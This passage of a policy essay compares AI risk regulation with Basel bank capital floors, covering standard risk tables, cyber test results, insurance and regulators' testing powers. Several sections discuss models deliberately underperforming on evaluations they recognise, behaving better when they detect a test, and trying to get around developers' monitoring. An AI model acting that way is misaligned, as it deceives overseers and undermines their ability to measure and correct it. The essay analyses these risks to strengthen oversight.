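Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. They chose the access factors themselves, without data. The $500 billion figure has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone moves the result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Almost three-quarters of the harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders probably use AI most. If better defences eliminated that part, about $18 billion would remain.

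All of these results for public access are far above $1 billion, so the conclusion is the same whichever input is right. For vetted customers, the answer changes with the assumptions. A table this rough could therefore be enough to decide some cases but not others. The $1 billion threshold is also an awkward fit, because it comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. A billion dollars of small frauds spread over a year is a different problem from one attack on a power grid. A table meant for catastrophes would need its own estimates for rare, severe attacks.

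### Facts a regulator can check

A standard figure is useful only if the developer can't influence it much. The number of users is easy to verify, but test results are more like a bank's own estimates than they seem, because the developer can influence them.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. No model completed it before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview in six out of ten. Success depends on how many tokens (the small units of text that models work in) the model may process during the attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that set its own limit could therefore raise or lower its result, much as a bank can by choosing which years of defaults to use. The proposal fixes the limit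 at 100 million tokens and requires testers to register the number of attempts in advance.

The first step on their scale applies when a model's completion rate is "distinguishable from zero". They test this with a confidence interval so that one lucky attempt doesn't trigger the step. But the type of interval they chose has a lower end above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so a single completion would trigger it. The chance of that depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the step in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. A regulator using this test would need to set the number of attempts itself or require a minimum success rate.

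Models can also underperform on purpose, and Mehta cites research in which advanced models did so on evaluations they recognised. This would lower the standard figure along with the developer's, so a floor would give no protection.

The effectiveness of safeguards is the hardest fact to verify. An auditor would need to know how often false identities get through a developer's checks, how often users get around its filters and monitoring, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself. Anterola and colleagues think some of these measurements may not exist publicly. Where they are missing, the table should give little or no credit for safeguards, which would give developers a reason to grant auditors access. The Federal Reserve similarly assigns high loss rates when a bank's data are too poor to use.

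Mehta suggests counting each hour of testing for less if the tester depends on the developer or has limited access to the model. In his example, a company's own staff do 1,200 hours of testing with full access, but these count as 360 because the staff have little independence. A contractor's 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because its access is more restricted. The total falls from 1,680 hours to 588. The weights are placeholders, and hours are a poor measure of what testers found, but a rule like this would limit the credit a developer could earn from large amounts of testing that isn't independent.

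For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not produce a defensible number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Most tests measure what a model knows about planning, and few cover producing the agent in usable form or releasing it, the stages with the gravest consequences. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so a model that helps greatly with planning might raise the overall chance of success only a little. A regulator could respond as the Basel Committee did to assets with too few defaults, by refusing to rely on developers' estimates and instead fixing the safeguards for any model above a certain capability.

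### No record of losses

One objection to any such table is that AI has caused no catastrophe from which to calculate the entries. One reply is that bank risk weights were also rough, especially in Basel I, but regulators could still build on them. Mehta similarly defends imperfect scores because they force someone to make and document an estimate, tie it to specific controls and let outsiders review it.

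The reply is only partly convincing. In 1988, banks had decades of experience with mortgages and company loans, and the Committee knew which had lost more. Its weights could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but mortgages were unlikely to be a hundred times riskier than it thought. An AI table could contain a hundredfold error without anyone noticing.

The objection is also too sweeping, because data exist on ordinary harm. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out six steps for turning test results into risk estimates, points out that such data can expose a bad model. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, somebody should review the model.

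That check would catch a very large overestimate but little else. The extra $68 billion that Mythos Preview might cause is about 14% of the central estimate for cybercrime, a small change given that the estimates range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys that used the same method every year could detect a change of that size more easily, although they could not show that AI had caused it. A good record on phishing is weak evidence about an attack that has never happened, just as mortgage losses in ordinary years were a poor guide to 2008.

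A rough table can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. If its figure for models that anyone can download is too low, developers will have a reason to release more of them, as banks once moved towards the riskiest loans in each Basel I category. The table must also avoid zeros, such as the zero risk weight that in effect exempts the safest government bonds from the output floor. In Mehta's formula, a very capable model that is cut off from other systems has a reach near zero and so a score near zero. He therefore adds a small minimum reach for any model above a certain capability, since a developer can quickly connect such a model to other systems.

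Finally, the table has to place the clearest cases correctly above or below the limit. Events in April 2026 show why a common table could help even if its numbers are rough. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 crossed a cyber threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and OpenAI added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks. Any table that counted a completed attack as dangerous would have covered both models.

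### How soon the table would go out of date

Under Basel's timetable, the output floor will be ten years old before it takes full effect. An AI table could not last nearly as long, because model capabilities are changing too quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports growth in what the evaluator METR calls a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds in half its attempts. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

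A table that used the time horizon as an input would move new models into higher rows automatically, but it would soon run out of rows. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and a model released a year later might have a horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. If the top row covered everything above 27 hours, that model would get the same standard figure as one with a horizon of 28 hours.

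A table with fixed entries would also fail by going out of date. Suppose that risk rises in proportion to the time horizon, which nobody has shown. If the correct standard figure for the model in the example is 1 in 1,000, a table one year out of date would give 1 in 10,000. With x at 0.1, the floor would be 1 in 100,000, exactly what the developer reported, so it would have no effect.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equal to about four months of growth. A regulator could therefore use the trend to decide how often to revise the table, but shouldn't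 pass or fail a model because of a small difference in its measured horizon.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Nearly all tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are similarly difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In a table whose rows each covered a tenfold range, the two jumps would count as equal steps.

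Others doubt that the trend describes real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's horizon had grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If the trend does overstate what models can do in real work, a table tied to the time horizon would raise the standard figures too fast. But everyday work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, and an attacker can choose targets that suit the model, so neither measure is a good proxy for danger.

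Revising the table every few months would be easier if the regulator could change entries without a full rule-making, a requirement that held back the American mortgage regulator. The regulator could also give the table an expiry date. For example, x might double automatically after six months without an update, so that delay would make the floor stricter instead of weaker. Developers, who know most about their newest models, would then have a reason to help update the table.

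### What a higher figure should trigger

When the output floor raises a bank's risk figure, the bank must hold more capital, which can cover losses whatever their cause. An AI developer could not cover the losses from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in this way. Mehta points out that AI also has no equivalent of the central bank, which can lend to the whole system in a crisis. Raising an AI developer's risk figure therefore has to serve more to prevent harm than to pay for it.

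| Consequence | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More testing and safeguards | Can make harm less likely | Effect is hard to measure |
| Limits on release | Fewer people can misuse the model | Risks inside the company remain |
| Insurance or financial security | Pays for some losses afterwards | Cannot cover the worst ones |

Mehta relies on the first of these, together with limits on how a company uses the model. In his example, an invented model has a high score, too little independent testing and unreliable behaviour in long tasks. Its developer must cut most of the model's connections to other systems, stop it from writing to software that other products use, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it. The requirements could come in steps, which suits an uncertain figure. If the standard figure is ten times too high, the developer loses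 some weeks to an unnecessary audit, whereas if a single limit decides everything, the same error could keep a useful model off the market.

A developer can reduce the number of misuse attempts by limiting a model's release to vetted companies or to its own staff. Anterola and colleagues find that, under their central assumptions, internal use is the only option that clearly keeps the extra cyber harm within acceptable bounds. However, restricting a model to staff does nothing to stop it from acting against its developer's wishes, and Mehta designed his scheme for internal models because they are often the most capable and the least regulated. A floor on misuse risk alone could push dangerous models out of public view without making them safe, so the floor would need a separate standard figure for internal use.

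Insurance is the closest equivalent to bank capital for AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses requiring only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. It warns against letting developers use insurers they own, because the largest AI companies would then insure themselves and no outsider would judge their risk. It suggests encouraging the industry to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, as American nuclear operators did. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to check their safety. But the members would also be competitors with a common interest in low premiums, so the mutual would not be fully independent.

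*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual, and adds catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. It proposes strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, so developers would be liable without proof of fault. Insurers could then concentrate on how dangerous the technology is rather than on how a court might divide the blame.

A floor could set a minimum price for such cover, but the price might matter little. For $1 billion of cover, the expected yearly loss in the example is $10,000 using the developer's figure, $100,000 with the floor and $1 million using the standard figure. Even $1 million would be small compared with what Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation. Insurers would charge much more than the expected loss, because they need capital to back the cover and would not trust the estimate. Their terms, such as inspections before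 a release, would probably influence developers more than the premium.

Insurability is also a problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for an insurable risk, including that someone can assess its probability and severity and that the maximum loss has a known bound. A contract can cap the payment, but that leaves the victims of a larger disaster without cover and doesn't help anyone estimate the probability. Insurance would work better for large but limited accidents, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals for a week, than for the worst outcomes. The other two consequences have to deal with the worst outcomes, and stepped controls are the better place to start while the figures are this uncertain.

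No regulator can yet impose such consequences through a common floor. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard that applies to all companies.

### Safety work, bunching and exemptions

A floor weakens the incentive to make a model safer unless the table accounts for the improvement. If the table in the example had no entry for safeguards, the standard figure would be 1 in 200 and the floor 1 in 2,000, which is ten times the limit, however much the developer spent on them. With the entry, safeguards that an audit found to reduce the risk tenfold instead of fivefold would lower the standard figure to 1 in 2,000. The floor would then equal the limit, and the model could be released.

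Developers can earn credit only for safeguards that auditors know how to measure. A developer that found a new way to check whether a model was hiding its intentions would get no credit until the regulator added it to the table. Developers might then work on the safeguards in the table and neglect better ones. The regulator could let them apply for provisional credit, backed by independent tests, but each application would give them another chance to argue for a lower risk figure.

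A floor would also make developers' reported figures cluster. If the floor is 1 in 10,000, developers whose honest estimates are 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 90,000 would both report 1 in 10,000, and neither would gain from a more precise estimate. A developer whose true figure is 1 in 3,000 may also report 1 in 10,000 if understating its risk saves it more than it expects to lose in penalties. A bank slightly above its floor may understate its risk for the same reason. Where the floor is below the limit, reported figures would cluster just under the limit. With a standard figure of 1 in 5,000 and a floor of 1 in 50,000, a developer that believed its risk was 1 in 10,000 could report 1 in 25,000 and pass.

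Disclosing both the developer's own estimate and the standard figure, as Mehta proposes, would preserve some of the information that a floor removes. If one developer's estimates were always a hundred times lower than the standard figures and its competitors' were five times lower, auditors would know to examine that developer first. Developers would still need a reason to produce honest estimates, so the regulator would have to penalise false ones even when the floor made them irrelevant to the decision.

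Developers would press for exemptions, as banks have. One country's retreat from a floor can also lead others to reconsider theirs. Risk.net's *EU weighs response to US dropping Basel capital floors* reported that European regulators were debating how to react to the American plan. An AI floor would be even easier to weaken quietly than a bank floor, because its entries differ by multiples instead of percentages. In the example, doubling the credit for audited safeguards is enough to allow the release of a model that would otherwise be refused, and few people outside the industry could judge whether the change was justified.

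## Whether a regulator could run its own model of AI risk

An AI regulator would need its own estimate to find an error in a figure above a floor. The Federal Reserve makes such estimates for large banks, using data and a scenario common to all of them and mostly its own models, and the results have consequences for the banks. Public bodies that test AI models have some of these tools, but none has them all.

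### Data from every developer

The EU has strong legal powers to get information. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai). Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

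A stress test requires every developer to report the same figures for the same dates, so occasional requests for data would not be enough. A regular return could cover how many people use each model, how much attempted misuse the developer detected, how much of it the safeguards stopped, and what the developer has changed since the last return.

The definitions would have to match too. Suppose ten people each send a model 100 harmful requests, and its filter blocks 99 from each person. A developer that counts requests would report that the filter stopped 99% of misuse, while one that counts people would report that it stopped nobody, since all ten got a request through.

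The return should also include incidents, because a regulator can't ask about something it hasn't heard of. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

The United States relies on developers to cooperate. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

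### One scenario for every model

A scenario for AI misuse would describe an attack rather than a recession, specifying who is using the model, how much time and money they have, what they target and how well it is defended.

Zero Energy, a simulated company network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes close to being a regulator's own model of AI risk for one kind of attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from a security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in.

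*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The paper calls this a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

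AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The closest real situation is one where a thief has copied the model and uses it to attack a fairly secure company while nobody is watching the network. That could happen, but it is a much harsher scenario than a member of the public misusing the released model.

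Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. They are far weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. A regulator would need to test many networks, much as a bank needs many borrowers to estimate a default rate.

AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models later. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a British and American assessment, shows what a comparison could look like. It compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with other models on a shared benchmark and gives a margin of error for each.

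### From a test result to a probability of harm

A test shows what a model can do under set conditions, which is only one part of a probability of harm.

The Federal Reserve can project losses in a recession because it has records of how defaults rose with unemployment. No such records link an AI model's success in attacking a simulated network to real-world damage.

The table splits the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack into four steps. The ranges are invented, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

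| Step | Range | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year using the model | 100 to 1,000 | Developer, police and intelligence agencies |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% to 1% | Developer and outside testers |
| Share of those that break into the target | 5% to 50% | Regulator, from its own tests |
| Share of break-ins that cause a catastrophe | 0.1% to 1% | Operators of power grids, hospitals and the like |

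Multiplying the middle values, measured by ratio, gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. Each range spans one power of ten. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the range for the result spans

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 powers of ten

or from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. If the regulator's tests settled the third step exactly, the range would shrink to √3, or 1.73 powers of ten. The top would still be 54 times the bottom, compared with 100 times before. Better simulated networks alone would therefore do little to make the final figure more certain.

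A stress test can avoid part of this problem because it doesn't need the probability of the scenario. The Federal Reserve estimates what a bank would lose in a severe recession, without estimating how likely that recession is. An AI regulator could assume 1,000 serious attempts on each model and estimate the harm that would follow. The number of attempts would be a judgement, like the 10% unemployment rate in the Federal Reserve's scenario, but it would be the same for every developer.

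For loss of control, the scenario could assume that a model tries to get around its developer's monitoring. The regulator would then measure how often the monitoring catches it, which is much easier than estimating how likely the model is to try.

A regulator could use the resulting figures to rank models and see where safeguards were weakest. But it could not compare them directly with a limit such as 1 in 20,000 a year, or with a standard figure for yearly risk. It would have to set a separate limit for harm within the scenario.

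### A result with consequences

No public body has a formula for AI like the one that turns a bank's stress-test result into a capital buffer.

The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, its spokesman said in September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These heavy penalties resemble closing a bank more than raising its capital buffer. A regulator with an uncertain risk estimate would hesitate to use them, but could more easily justify requiring another audit or a slower release.

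In the American scheme, a model that passes a secret threshold for cyber capability becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government may then ask for early access. AISI is a research organisation, so its results have no legal effect by themselves. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release but published the result about two weeks after it. Its findings supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given the model.

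### Replacing the developer's estimate or challenging it

A regulator could replace a developer's estimate with its own, as the Federal Reserve does with banks, or challenge it, as the ECB does. Replacing the estimate would require more expertise inside the regulator than challenging it.

Public bodies are small compared with the companies they test. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Anthropic alone plans to spend an average of at least 20 times CAISSI's budget on evaluation each year.

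Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the Zero Energy test cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost about $2,000. But people who can build a realistic test are scarce, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which covers one network and one kind of harm. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the test to hold up for much longer.

Computing power would matter more for questions about how training changes a model's behaviour. To answer these questions independently, a regulator might have to repeat part of the training, which few public bodies could afford.

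A regulator could challenge developers' figures sooner than it could run its own model. The AI Office already has the power to ask a developer for its assumptions and the evidence behind them, but it would first have to insist on numbers instead of ratings such as "low". If a developer then assumed that its safeguards would stop 99.9% of attempts, and outside testers found that they stopped 98%, the developer would have to explain the difference, because the testers' figure means that 20 times as many attempts get through.

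When challenged, a developer can usually find a technical reason for a low figure, because it knows far more about its model than the regulator does. The regulator can limit this problem by substituting its own figures for the steps it can measure, as the ECB has done with most of banks' income projections. In the example, an AI regulator could use its own tests for the share of attempts that break into the target, require outside tests of the safeguards, and challenge the developer on the rest. If the developer had assumed a 5% success rate and the regulator's tests gave 50%, the final figure would rise tenfold before any argument about the other steps.

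This would need more access than an ordinary customer has:

- the released model and the strongest internal one, with safeguards on and off
- the developer's records of misuse and of failures in its safeguards
- the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, where the developer keeps it
- notice of later changes, so that a test result doesn't outlive the model it describes

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, so the 30 days in the American scheme would be enough to run an existing test, but not to build a new one after discovering that the old one had become too easy.

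### Training to the test

AI developers can exploit a known test more directly than banks can, because developers can train a model on the test itself or on very similar tasks.

An old test may reveal little about how a model will do on new tasks. ExploitBench, the benchmark in the Kimi K3 assessment, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze. The gap does not prove that OpenAI trained the model on the test, because the new flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the old ones in its ordinary training data. Either way, the first score would have been a poor guide to what the model could do with a newly discovered flaw.

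Familiarity with the tasks probably raised that score, if it had any effect. But when a regulator penalizes dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to lower scores. They could train a model to fail or refuse the known tasks even though it can still do similar ones. A regulator should therefore compare results on known and new tasks, and investigate a large gap in either direction.

The same applies to safeguards. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting around its restrictions) that testers had already found. These checks are worth doing, but they can only show that the company has closed the old gaps. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are better evidence about gaps nobody had found yet.

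### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Deliberate underperformance, as in the research Mehta cites, would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, and unusually good behaviour during tests could make misalignment look rarer.

Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 300 runs. If it never recognised the test, its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if it recognised the test in 270 of the runs, only the other 30 are good evidence, and the rate could be as high as about 10%. To interpret the result, a regulator would have to know how often the model recognised the test. The regulator could look for signs in the model's written reasoning, although a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

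More realistic tests should help, because a test made from real work is probably harder for a model to recognise than one made from scratch. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. One of the tests was a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal uses of Codex, the company's coding agent. The difficulty for a regulator is that the developer owns the records of that work and, in this case, also designed the test and reported the result. The AI Office could ask for a random sample of such records and build its own simulation from them.

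### Secret tests and outside scrutiny

The United States keeps its benchmarking process classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models. Officials finalized the voluntary tests in August but did not immediately disclose what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

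Publishing current test questions would let developers train on them, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons might help an attacker. But keeping them secret also hides the regulator's mistakes. Outsiders know to treat the Zero Energy results with some caution because AISI disclosed the setup error. If a classified test had a similar error, nobody outside the government would know to be cautious about its results.

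The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and, unlike many private evaluators, don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

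The regulator could address much of the problem this way without publishing the questions. It could also publish its methods, overall results and known errors, and release old questions once it had replaced them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes an American programme that will use exclusive data to grade models, which should make training to the test harder. The regulator would still have to pay for new questions. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also be able to see the questions during the test. The regulator would then need either a copy of the model or a guarantee that nobody keeps the logs.

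A regulator has a stronger case for keeping its test questions secret than for hiding the calculation that turns the results into a risk figure. Outside criticism would matter even more for an AI risk model than it did for the American mortgage model, because the regulator would have fewer past losses to use in correcting it.

### Shared blind spots

Two estimates that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. The British and American governments used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, and OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra. If the benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack, all three assessments would miss it.

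AISI reduced this risk by building a new network with security specialists instead of relying on a developer's test. For chemistry, CAISSI instead worked with Scale AI. The first benchmark from their partnership is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knows the field well, but it has also sold training data to AI developers, so it may share some of their assumptions about what makes a good test.

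The choice of which risks to test can create a larger blind spot than any particular benchmark. The American order covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer and a regulator could agree fully about those and both overlook a model's ability to manipulate people. A second cyber test would not reveal the omission, but incident reports might. Specialists from outside AI might also reveal it if the regulator asked them to look for harms that neither side had listed.

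### When information is missing

An AI regulator has even more reason than the Federal Reserve to count missing data against a company, because developers hold most of the evidence and gain from withholding the most damaging parts.

The regulator's assumption about untested safeguards affects whether a developer gains by refusing tests. Suppose the safeguards of five developers stop 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 80% of test attacks, and a sixth developer refuses testing. If the regulator uses the median, it assumes that 5% of attacks get through the sixth developer's safeguards. If 15% really get through, refusing cuts that developer's estimated risk by two-thirds. If the regulator uses the worst of the five results, it assumes 20%, and the same developer would do better to cooperate. But a developer whose safeguards let 40% through would still gain by refusing. With so few developers to compare,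 the safest rule is to assume that untested safeguards stop no attacks.

The rule should apply only to information that a developer could provide. Nobody knows how many criminal groups would use a new model to attack a power grid, and a developer couldn't find out from its own records. The regulator should set such numbers in the common scenario. Developers will also object that some records are trade secrets. The regulator should let them report those records in confidence, as banks do, but should not let them leave the information out.

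An adverse assumption would also take effect sooner than a fine, because the regulator could apply it on the day a return was late and remove it when the data arrived. The EU would still need a rule that tied the resulting figure to a consequence. The American scheme would first have to become compulsory, because a developer that stays out has no official figure for the regulator to raise.
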